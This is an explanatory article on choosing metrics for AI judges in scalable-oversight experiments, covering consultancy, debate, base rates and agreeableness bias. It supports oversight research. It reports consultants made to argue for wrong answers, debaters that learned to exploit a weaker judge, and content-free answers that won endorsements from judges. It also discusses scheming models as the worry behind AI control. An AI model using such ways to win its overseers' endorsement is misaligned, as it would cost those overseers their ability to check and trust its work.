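# Choosing metrics for AI judges when oversight protocols change the base rate

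## What does an AI judge decide, and what is its base rate?

An AI judge is a language model that reads an answer to a question, usually one written by another language model, and labels it correct or incorrect. Developers use AI judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many tasks have no exact check such as a unit test or an answer key. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Statistically, the judge is a yes/no classifier. It may write pages of reasoning first, but its output is one of two labels, so anyone who knows the true labels can count how often the judge is right.

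Some judges instead pick the better of two answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, distinguishes preference evaluation, which yields a win rate, from accuracy evaluation, which grades each response by itself and estimates how often a model is right. When a judge grades answers one at a time, the share that is correct is not fixed in advance. It could be 10% or 95%, and a reader who does not know the share will have trouble interpreting the judge's record.

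### Where the verdicts go

Developers commonly use AI judges to score models. A developer runs a model on a set of prompts, the judge labels each response, and the share labelled correct is the model's score. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) describe the same procedure in *Balanced Accuracy* for task pass rates, safety violations and false refusals, and note that these figures inform decisions about releasing a model.

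Verdicts also serve as training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader rewards the good attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to write short Python programs. Depending on the run, the reward came from real unit tests or from a language model that read the program and predicted whether it would pass each test. The best score on held-out problems (roughly, the share of tests passed) was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.487 before training. Each judge had only one training run, and the two judges differed in more than their error rates, so we can't tell from the gap between them which kind of mistake lowered the score.

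The third use is comparing protocols, the rules that fix what the judge sees before its verdict. This is part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Researchers take questions with known answers, keep those answers from the judge, vary the protocol and compare the verdicts with the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked language-model judges about stories the judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 48% of the time unaided, 54% after hearing one advocate and 76% after a debate. More recent results are less uniform. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate improved GPT-5.2's verdicts but appeared to worsen Claude Sonnet 4's.

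The last two uses overlap, since a protocol that yields good verdicts could also supply rewards. Carro and colleagues cite Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters against a weaker judge. The training raised accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### What the judge sees under each protocol

In direct question answering, the simplest arrangement, the judge gets no help. Researchers use the name for two slightly different tasks. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the judge picks one of two possible answers to a question. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge sees only the problem and produces its own solution. The judge doesn't evaluate another model's work in either case, so direct question answering measures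 how well the judge does alone.

In openings-only consultancy, a second model, the proposer, writes an answer. The judge sees the problem and the answer, with no further argument, and rules on the answer. Elasky and colleagues consider this the closest of their protocols to the ordinary use of a language model as a reward model.

Assigned consultancy adds advocacy, and may add it on behalf of a falsehood. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced it with human judges. It runs as follows:

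1. The experimenter takes a question with one correct and one incorrect answer.
2. The experimenter assigns one of the two to an expert, the consultant, with even odds.
3. The consultant argues for the assigned answer, whether or not it is true, while the judge asks questions.
4. The judge chooses between the two answers, having seen the question, both options and one side's case.

Khan et al. and Kenton et al. replace the coin toss by running every question twice, once for each answer, so the consultant is wrong in exactly half of the sessions. Michael et al. meant the design to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which people cannot tell true outputs from false ones and so reward models for sounding truthful.

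In open consultancy, which Roger (2024) proposed as a better baseline, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. A non-expert judge estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and that estimate becomes the consultant's reward. As before, the judge reads one answer and one argument for it, but the model now chooses the answer. In a reply to Roger's post, one of the debate researchers explained why their own experiments had kept even odds of the answer being correct. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who always defers to it will also be right 90% of the time without supervising anything, which makes it hard to measure how much information the protocol itself contributes.

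Researchers have implemented open consultancy in two ways. Kenton and colleagues reused existing sessions of assigned consultancy, keeping only those in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant model picks under direct question answering. Elasky and colleagues have the proposer write its own program or puzzle solution and then defend it in two speeches, and the judge has no rival answer to choose. Everyday chatbot use is much like this. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy.

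In two-sided debate, two models argue for opposing answers to the same question. Irving and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one. In Khan and colleagues' version, the debaters write simultaneously in each of three rounds, so each sees only what the other wrote in earlier rounds. Each argument is limited to 150 words. The judge then picks an answer after reading the question, both answers and the whole transcript.

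Proposer-critic debate drops the requirement that the two debaters oppose each other. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and commits to agreeing or disagreeing before any speeches begin. Both then speak for two rounds, and the judge, who has the problem, the solution and the transcript, rules only on the proposer's solution. Because the critic can agree, the judge may hear both debaters recommend the same verdict. Elasky and colleagues also ran a shorter version in which the judge sees only the solution and the critic's opening.

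The form of the judge's verdict depends on the protocol. When the judge evaluates a single solution, it either accepts or rejects it. When it chooses between two answers after a consultancy, choosing the consultant's answer counts as accepting that answer. In a two-sided debate where the judge must pick a side, it accepts exactly one answer and rejects the other. But in experiments published in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako gave the judge two independently written solutions and allowed it to accept both or reject both.

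### Four outcomes

We call a verdict of "correct" an endorsement, or a positive verdict. An answer can be correct or incorrect, and the judge can endorse it or not, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented judge that reads 100 answers, 80 of which are correct.

| | Judge endorses | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 72 (true positives) | 8 (false negatives) | 80 |
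| Answer is incorrect | 10 (false positives) | 10 (true negatives) | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

In these counts, the judge endorses 72 of the 80 correct answers, so its true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers it endorses, is 0.9. Medical statisticians call this rate sensitivity, and machine learning researchers usually call it recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect answers that the judge endorses, which is 10 of 20, or 0.5. The true negative rate (TNR), or specificity, is the share of incorrect answers that the judge rejects. It equals one minus the FPR, so it is also 0.5 here.

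All of these metrics measure how the judge rules on answers, given whether they are actually correct. Precision instead starts from the judge's verdict and measures the share of endorsed answers that are correct. For this judge that is 72 of 82, or about 0.88. Precision and FPR are easy to confuse because both involve the 10 false positives. Those 10 make up 12% of the judge's endorsements but 50% of the incorrect answers it sees.

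Papers differ in which verdict they call "positive". In the safety examples of Collot and colleagues, a positive verdict means the judge found a policy violation. In a paper that uses "positive" for acceptable responses, their true positive rate would be called the true negative rate.

### Two base rates

In statistics, a base rate is how common something is in a population before anyone tests individual cases. With an AI judge, the term can refer to either of two numbers, and people discussing protocols can easily confuse them.

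The prevalence is the share of judged answers that are correct. It is a property of the batch of answers and does not depend on the judge's verdicts. The endorsement rate is the share of answers that the judge calls correct, rightly or wrongly. In the table, the prevalence is 80% and the endorsement rate is 82%. Anyone with the judge's output can compute the endorsement rate, but computing the prevalence requires true labels from tests, an answer key or human graders. People often use a judge because they lack such labels.

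A protocol's design may fix the prevalence of correct answers, the rate at which the judge accepts answers, both or neither. Assigned consultancy fixes the prevalence at one half but lets the judge accept any share of the consultant's answers. In two-sided debate, both rates are one half if both answers to each question are counted, regardless of the judge's skill. The open formats and proposer-critic debate fix neither rate. Their prevalence is how often the consultant or proposer is right, which for the consultant in Kenton and colleagues' study was between 71% and 88%, depending on the type of task.

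Prevalence and endorsement rate are distinct, but arithmetic ties them together. Every endorsement falls either on a correct answer or on an incorrect one. Correct answers make up a share of the batch equal to the prevalence, and the judge endorses a fraction TPR of them. Incorrect answers make up the rest, and the judge endorses a fraction FPR of those. So:

endorsement rate = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

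For the judge in the table, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82, which matches the 82 endorsements in the bottom row. It is an accounting identity, so it holds for any judge and batch as long as all its terms come from the same verdicts. Collot et al. and Fiedler both start from this formula.

The endorsement rate can be rewritten as FPR + prevalence × (TPR − FPR). If the judge's TPR and FPR stay fixed as prevalence rises from zero to one, the endorsement rate moves in a straight line from the FPR to the TPR. The hypothetical judge would therefore endorse 50% of a batch with no correct answers, and only 90% of a batch in which every answer was correct.

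*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation to show why the share of answers judged correct is a poor estimate of the share that are correct. In the extreme case, a judge endorses every answer, so every model scores 100%. The paper's more typical judge has an FPR of 0.3 and misses one correct answer in ten. It endorses 60% of a model's answers when half are correct and 84% when 90% are correct. This judge overestimates the accuracy of models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates it for those above.

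At the crossover, the two base rates are equal, even though the judge still makes mistakes. The invented judge reaches its crossover when five in six answers are correct. Given 60 answers, 50 of them correct, it endorses 45 of the correct ones and 5 of the incorrect ones. Its 50 endorsements match the number of correct answers, but ten of its 60 verdicts are wrong. An endorsement rate that equals the prevalence is therefore no evidence that the judge endorsed the right answers.

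Suppose a research team changes the protocol, and the invented judge now endorses 86 answers in 100 instead of 82. The new protocol may have led the proposer to write better answers, so that 90 are now correct, while the judge has not changed. It would then endorse 81 of the 90 correct answers and 5 of the 10 incorrect ones. Or the answers may be no better, with 80 still correct, but a persuasive speech has made the judge more willing to agree. It would then endorse 74 of the 80 correct answers and 12 of the 20 incorrect ones, two more of each than before.

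An experiment can sometimes be designed to rule out a change in the answers. Elasky and colleagues hold the proposer's initial answers fixed across matched protocols, so any difference in verdicts has to come from what else the judge was shown. When each protocol produces its own answers, both the answers and the judge's behavior can change, and the two changes can affect a score in opposite directions. A single score combines prevalence, TPR and FPR, and very different combinations of the three can produce the same value, so a change in the score alone does not show whether the answers or the judge's behavior changed.

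## How do oversight protocols change the base rates?

Protocols change the prevalence of correct answers mainly by changing who picks the answers. Assigned consultancy fixes prevalence at one half, while in an open protocol it equals the stronger model's accuracy. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro, preferred the correct answer on 88% of questions about an article, 84% of text questions without an article and 71% of questions with images. Moving from assigned to open consultancy therefore raised prevalence by 21 to 38 percentage points with the same consultant and judges.

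A higher share of correct answers is enough to raise the endorsement rate. The hypothetical judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.5 would endorse 70% of answers in assigned consultancy, where half are correct, and 85% when 88% are correct. The judge is equally easy to persuade in both protocols, but an experimenter who looked only at endorsement rates might conclude that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe.

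### When the model chooses its answer

Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave each question two possible answers. Their judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all far weaker than current models, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. They compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer the model prefers and the other must argue for the alternative. For each protocol, they recorded the win rate, which is how often the judge sided with the consultant or protagonist. This is the same as the endorsement rate.

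In open consultancy, the judges were about as convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. Such a judge has a nearly equal TPR and FPR, so its endorsement gives almost no information about whether the answer is correct. In open debate, the judges followed the protagonist's wrong choices much less often and its correct choices slightly less often. The endorsement rate was at least as high in open consultancy as in open debate on every type of task.

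Judges were still more accurate overall in open consultancy than in debate on the article questions. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate under both protocols, and weaker judges were more accurate in consultancy. The prevalence of correct choices helps explain this. They outnumbered wrong ones by about seven to one on the article questions, so a small loss of accuracy on correct choices could cancel a large gain on wrong ones.

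Letting the model choose which answer to argue for also changes which wrong answers the judge sees. Judges did about equally well in open and assigned consultancy when the consultant argued for the correct answer, but they did worse in open consultancy when it argued for an incorrect one. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, whereas an experimenter assigns wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike. If so, judges see fewer wrong answers in an open protocol, but those answers tend to be harder to catch.

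In July 2024, Kenton and colleagues revised their open-role plots after finding a bug in their filter for selecting sessions. The filter had used the answer the weak judge preferred instead of the one the consultant preferred, so the base rate in the first version of "open consultancy" was that of a weaker model. Fixing the filter raised the judges' accuracy in open consultancy to roughly the consultant's accuracy, which is about what one would expect if the judges mostly deferred to the consultant.

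Roger's original argument for the protocol, in *Open consultancy*, was about trained consultants, whereas Kenton and colleagues only prompted theirs. If the best case for the correct answer to a question is more convincing to the judge than the best case for the incorrect one, a consultant rewarded for convincing the judge will learn to choose the correct answer, even if it would rather mislead. After training, Roger would adopt whatever answer the consultant picks without asking the judge for a verdict, so the accuracy of the whole method would equal the prevalence.

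If the wrong answer is easier to argue for, the same training pushes prevalence down, though in assigned consultancy half the answers would still be correct. Another researcher raised this objection in the comments on Roger's post, noting that a non-expert could find an argument that the square root of 3 is rational just as plausible as an argument that it is irrational. Roger replied that it is an empirical question when and for which tasks this becomes a problem. The 71% to 88% that Kenton and colleagues measured doesn't settle it, because those figures describe a model stating its preferred answer, and a model trained to persuade might choose differently.

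Roger also noted that prevalence can affect the judge. If a judge learns that the consultant is nearly always right, it has good reason to endorse answers on weak evidence. In the extreme case, it gives every answer full marks, and the consultant can no longer learn anything from the reward. Roger therefore recommended training the judge on randomly assigned answers and having it score each argument as if the side had been chosen at random. One of the debate researchers suggested in reply that supervisors could concentrate on cases where the model tends to err, which would bring the prevalence among the judged answers back towards one half.

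### Endorsement when the answers stay the same

Elasky and colleagues (May 2026) kept the answers the same across formats, which isolates each protocol's effect on the judge. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as proposer and critic and a weaker one as judge. Three pairs worked on just under a thousand competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests. The other two pairs worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new one. A puzzle solution counted as correct only if it matched the target grid exactly.

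The judge ruled on each answer in four formats: openings-only consultancy, open consultancy ("consultancy" in the table below), proposer-critic debate ("debate"), and a version of that debate with only the critic's opening ("openings-only debate").

Elasky and colleagues report the judge's errors as shares of all answers, but they don't report endorsement rates. The endorsement rates in the table are derived by taking the share of answers that are correct, subtracting the correct answers the judge rejected, and adding the incorrect ones it endorsed. For Opus 4.5 in openings-only consultancy, that is 60.5 − 21.0 + 16.0 = 55.5%. The last column, the share of answers the critic agreed with, is also derived.

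| Proposer and critic / judge | Correct answers | Openings-only consultancy | Consultancy | Openings-only debate | Debate | Critic agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5% | 55.5% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5% | 65.0% | 75.0% | 71.7% | 70.8% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 86.0% | 86.2% | 78.2% | 79.0% | 77.4% |
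| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 62.7% | 68.2% | 64.9% | 72.6% | 67.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 77.0% | 76.6% | 79.4% | 77.8% | 82.0% |

The Gemini consultancy run did not always use the same answers as the other formats, so its 75.0% comes from counting the verdicts that changed in each direction. Some runs also used slightly different sets of problems, which could move a figure by a few tenths of a point.

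Without any argument from the proposer, Opus 4.5 endorsed 66 of the 119 answers, fewer than the 72 that were correct. After reading the proposer's one-sided defense, it endorsed 102. The defense changed 39 verdicts from rejection to endorsement and three the other way. The net gain of 36 endorsements consisted of 22 correct answers and 14 incorrect ones. Opus 4.5 can solve only 29% of these puzzles itself. Elasky and colleagues report that judges without a transcript tried to work out the rule themselves and sometimes rejected a correct grid because they had derived the wrong rule. The proposer's explanation helps judges avoid this mistake, but it also makes a wrong rule easier to accept.

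In the larger Qwen pairing, the same kind of speeches barely changed the endorsement rate, which was 86.0% before and 86.2% after. The judge still changed 115 of its 988 verdicts, 58 towards endorsement and 57 towards rejection. Carro and colleagues found a similar cancellation with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, where debate helped when the judge's initial view was right and hurt when it was wrong, with little change overall. A stable endorsement rate is therefore weak evidence that a protocol has no effect on the judge. The Qwen judge's initial endorsement rate was also 12 points above the share of answers that were correct, so it had less room than Opus 4.5 to become more lenient.

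Elasky and colleagues' claim that consultancy raises agreement with the proposer indiscriminately is too general for their data. Agreement clearly rises in the Opus pairing and in the smaller Qwen pairing, where 126 verdicts moved towards endorsement and 70 moved away from it. The Gemini pairing shifts the same way, 23 to 11, but with so few changes the imbalance could be chance. The larger Qwen pairing and the gpt-oss pairing show no net rise.

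Adding a critic lowered endorsement relative to consultancy in the first three pairings in the table, the same three where debate improved the study's main score. Whether debate makes a judge stricter depends on the baseline. Opus 4.5's endorsement rate was 7.5 points lower in debate than in consultancy, but almost 23 points higher than when it saw the answer alone. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate lowered endorsement by about 7 points against either baseline. Most of that drop came from incorrect answers. When the judge saw the critic's opening as well as the answer, its endorsement of incorrect answers fell by 35 points and its endorsement of correct ones rose by about 2.

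In these three pairings, the judge's endorsement rate in both debate formats was within two points of the critic's rate of agreement. Opus 4.5 had endorsed too few answers, and its rate rose towards its critic's, while the Qwen judge had endorsed too many, and its rate fell. This fits the finding of Elasky and colleagues that these judges largely adopted the critic's assessments. It also means that a critic that agrees too often can lead its judge to endorse too often. The Opus critic agreed with 79% of answers when 60.5% were correct, and its judge endorsed nearly as many.

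The smaller Qwen pairing is an exception. Its judge endorsed 64.9% of answers after the critic's opening and 72.6% after the full debate, the highest rate of any format for that pairing. The later speeches moved 104 verdicts towards endorsement and 28 towards rejection, even though the critic could object throughout. An adversarial format therefore does not guarantee a stricter judge. Two of the same researchers had already seen debate greatly increase wrong endorsements in a study published in February 2026.

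### Judges that already lean towards yes

The Qwen judge endorsed too many answers before anyone had argued for them. Researchers who benchmark AI judges have often found the same tendency. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to judge feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs written by high-school students. Language models also wrote the feedback, and human experts labelled every item from six of those models as valid or invalid. Most of the judges correctly identified over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this combination of a high TPR and a low TNR agreeableness bias.

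The bias was easy to miss because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge exactly at those two thresholds, with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, would endorse about 94% of a batch in which 92.5% of the items are valid, so it would look almost perfect. In assigned consultancy, where half the answers are correct, a judge with the same error rates would endorse about 86%. A researcher could easily attribute the excess endorsements to the consultant's persuasiveness, even though the judge was already that lenient.

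Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least agreeable of the 14 judges in the study. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest. With a simple majority vote, the judges together caught 19.2% of invalid items. When four rejections were enough to reject an item, they caught 30.9% and still endorsed 95.5% of the valid ones. These figures come from one kind of task and about 450 invalid items, so they don't establish how agreeable judges are in general.

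Other benchmarks show the same pattern, with exceptions. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were endorsements of incorrect answers. This share is weaker evidence than a pair of error rates because it rises with the proportion of incorrect answers in the batch. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, reports that a language-model judge had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2% on a set of mathematics problems. But it also reports that a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, endorsed only 2.0% of incorrect solutions and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Changing the judge can therefore affect the endorsement rate as much as changing the protocol.

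The review also covers attacks in which the "answer" is a single symbol or a stock opening phrase with no solution. On average, Llama-3-70B endorsed such answers 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. These answers contain no evidence, so a judge's endorsements can depend on other features of the text.

Even the examples in a judge's instructions can have this effect, as Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi found in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026). They gave Llama 3.1 8B four worked examples with verdicts, then had it accept or reject answers to questions about videos by comparing each answer with a reference answer. They kept the answers the same and varied how many of the four verdicts were "yes". Two human annotators labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another language model settled their disagreements.

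| Example verdicts | Judge accepts, first dataset (humans: 56.5%) | Judge accepts, second dataset (humans: 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| One yes, three no | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two yes, two no (two sets) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| Three yes, one no | 86.0% | 83.0% |

When most of its examples were "yes", the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points higher than the humans' on the first dataset and 19.5 points higher on the second. On the first dataset, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected only seven. Its acceptance rate did not show a matching drop when most of the examples were "no".

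Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers, so "yes" examples reinforced that tendency while "no" examples first had to overcome it. Their results give this little support, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the humans in three cases out of four. They also did not record how close the judge came to giving the opposite verdict, a measurement that would have tested the explanation directly.

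The experiment used one small judge and one set of examples skewed in each direction, and the "yes" set contained a different mix of question types. The jump is hard to dismiss because it was large on both datasets, but the asymmetry needs replication with more sets of examples. Other kinds of context can have a similar effect. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found that showing judges an earlier round of error-checking and repair made them more lenient but did not detectably improve their ability to tell right from wrong. Researchers who write separate instructions or examples for consultancy and debate may therefore change the endorsement rate before the judge reads any arguments.

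## When can accuracy be trusted?

Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that are right, whether they endorse a correct answer or reject an incorrect one. The main debate experiments of 2023 and 2024 used it to compare protocols.

The formula is like the one for the endorsement rate, except that incorrect answers now count when the judge rejects them:

accuracy = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × TNR

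A hypothetical judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.5 is right 82% of the time when 80% of answers are correct. When only half the answers are correct, its accuracy drops to 70%, even though its TPR and TNR have not changed.

*Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* rewrites accuracy as TNR + prevalence × (TPR − TNR). Accuracy rises with prevalence if the judge's TPR is higher than its TNR, falls if it is lower, and stays the same if the two are equal. Many AI judges tend to endorse answers, so a protocol that makes more answers correct will usually raise the judges' accuracy.

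The extreme case is a judge that endorses every answer. Its TPR is 1 and its TNR is 0, so its accuracy equals the prevalence, the share of answers that are correct. In the open consultancy of Kenton and colleagues, such a judge would have scored between 71% and 88%, depending on the type of task. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes an imaginary protocol, OpenTrust, in which a model picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. In the paper's test on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore beat many real protocols on accuracy, even though it involves no oversight.

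A judge with some skill can have lower accuracy than one with none. About 92.5% of the feedback in Jain and colleagues' data was valid. The table applies the formula to that data and to a batch in which half the feedback is valid.

| Judge | Accuracy, 92.5% valid | Accuracy, 50% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses everything | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| TPR of 96%, TNR of 25% | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (TPR of 83.8%, TNR of 53.5%) | 81.5% | 68.7% |

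The ranking reverses. Anyone who chose a judge by its accuracy on the first batch would pick the one that never reads the feedback.

### When leniency raises accuracy

Suppose the answers stay the same, but a new protocol makes the judge readier to endorse them. TPR and FPR both rise. The extra endorsements of correct answers add to accuracy and the extra endorsements of incorrect ones subtract from it, so accuracy goes up only if:

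prevalence × rise in TPR > (1 − prevalence) × rise in FPR

When half the answers are correct, accuracy improves only if TPR rises by more than FPR. When 80% are correct, FPR can rise by almost four times as much as TPR and accuracy will still improve. At 90%, FPR can rise by almost nine times as much.

Two invented cases show how misleading this can be. In the first, the new protocol makes the judge more lenient. In the second, it makes a lenient judge much stricter about wrong answers.

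| | Correct answers | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Accuracy if half were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, old protocol | 80% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| Case 1, new protocol | 80% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 80.0% | 57.5% |
| Case 2, old protocol | 90% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Case 2, new protocol | 90% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 88.0% | 80.0% |

In the first case, suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct. The judge now endorses 12 more correct answers and 10 more incorrect ones, so its accuracy rises by two percentage points. But it now endorses 16 of the 20 incorrect answers, up from 6.

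In the second case, 100 of the 1,000 answers are incorrect. The judge used to endorse 80% of these and now endorses only 30%, which prevents 50 wrong endorsements. But it also rejects 45 more correct answers, so accuracy rises by just half a point, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. Because so few answers are incorrect, even a very large improvement on them barely changes overall accuracy.

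Something like the first case happened in the puzzle experiments of Elasky and colleagues, where Opus 4.5 judged 119 answers, 72 of them correct. When it saw only the answers, it endorsed 47 correct and 19 incorrect ones, for an accuracy of 63.0%. After reading the proposer's defense, it endorsed 69 correct and 33 incorrect ones, for an accuracy of 69.7%. But its TPR rose by 30.6 points and its FPR by 29.8, so the same changes would have raised accuracy by only 0.4 points if half the answers had been correct. The gain may also be partly luck, since 25 verdicts changed for the better and 17 for the worse.

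Elasky and colleagues avoided accuracy as their main score because it favors judges that default to one verdict. Accuracy can also understate a gain from debate: in their larger Qwen pairing on code, debate raised accuracy by 7.6 points over consultancy and balanced accuracy by 14.3, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

### Experiments in which half the answers are correct

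Accuracy is the right metric if a judge will see the same mix of answers in use as in testing and both kinds of error are equally harmful. *Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing*, which deals with saliva tests for COVID-19 antibodies, makes a good case for accuracy. It argues that the most important task is to classify samples correctly, and that sensitivity and specificity matter because they determine how often a test does so.

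Accuracy works best for comparing protocols when the experimenter fixes the prevalence at one half in all of them. Accuracy then equals the average of TPR and TNR, which is balanced accuracy. A judge that endorses everything or rejects everything scores 50% under every protocol. Accuracy also doesn't depend on which verdict counts as "positive", and it is easy to explain to someone who knows no statistics. In the comments on the post by Elasky and colleagues, one of the researchers behind the earlier debate experiments argued that accuracy was fine for those studies because they averaged over the order of the answers and had a 50/50 prior in both debate and consultancy.

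Michael and colleagues ran the first of these comparisons in 2023. Nineteen people, many of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as experts and judges on questions about science fiction stories that only the experts could read. Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 as the expert, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two.

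Judges trusted human consultants far more than GPT-4, which the two overall accuracy figures don't show unless the consultancy results are split by whether the consultant was lying. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Overall accuracy with human consultants was 74%, so if they were honest in half the cases, judges must have believed them roughly 88% of the time in those cases. Judges believed GPT-4 74% of the time when it was honest and only 13% of the time when it was lying.

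The 50% prevalence also affects which consultancy looks better. If nine consultants in ten had been honest and the judges' error rates had stayed the same, accuracy would have been about 85% with human consultants and 75% with GPT-4. Accuracy in a balanced experiment gives equal weight to errors on correct and incorrect answers, but it doesn't measure how often a judge would be right when most answers are correct.

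Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with language models as the experts. They kept the even split between correct and incorrect answers and capped the transcripts of both protocols at 900 words. Language-model judges read every debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped. For human judges, the order was random.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
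| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Leniency explains much of the 22-point gap for language-model judges. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the AI judge in this study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. When half the consultants are wrong, a judge that agrees with 90% of them can be right at most 60% of the time, even if it believes every consultant who is right. A debate judge cannot be lenient in this way because it has to side with one debater against the other.

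The same arithmetic applies to the study's finding that accuracy falls as consultants become more persuasive. Half the consultants in this design are honest, so a consultant that always persuades the judge produces 50% accuracy. If 90% were honest, accuracy would be 90%. The decline is still a warning about judges who can't resist a good argument, but whether accuracy rises or falls with persuasiveness depends partly on how often the experimenter makes the consultant lie.

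### Is assigned consultancy too weak a baseline?

Several researchers have objected that debate wins these comparisons too easily. Kenton and colleagues, who used the design themselves, call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say the result only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Elasky and colleagues add that a model may be forced to defend an answer it would never have given.

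Michael and colleagues reply that consultancy is meant to simulate a worst case, in which human raters can't tell right from wrong and a model trained on their feedback learns to mislead them. Such a model is hard to study before it exists, so the experimenter tells the consultant to mislead. They acknowledge that a model trained on human feedback may be right more than half the time, but they chose even odds so that consultancy and debate would start from the same point.

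In the discussion of *Open consultancy*, the debate researcher who defended even odds as a way to compare protocols said they would not want to use such a consultancy to answer questions in practice. Roger accepted that assigned consultancy is useful for learning how to make debate work, but thought that someone who wants to know how best to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best alternative. Khan, who led the 2024 study, also thought open consultancy was the better baseline for AI control, where the main worry is that a model is scheming. He defended the assigned version for scalable oversight, where the main worry is that the judge lacks the expertise to tell a good argument from a bad one.

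Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested how much of debate's advantage comes from the weak baseline. Their untrained judge, GPT-4 Turbo, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, so they first trained it on human judgments to make it less credulous. They then compared debate with three kinds of consultancy on 433 questions about stories:

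- In single consultancy, the judge hears one consultant, who is right half the time. Accuracy was 68%.
- In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears a consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the experimenter averages the two results. Accuracy was 72%.
- In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's. Accuracy was 75%.

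Debate reached 77%, nine points above single consultancy. Letting the judge hear a case for each answer, without any rebuttals, closed seven of those points. This supports the objection, since most of the advantage came from hearing both sides and little from the debaters' replies to each other. The models in this study were small by current standards, and better debaters might use rebuttals more effectively.

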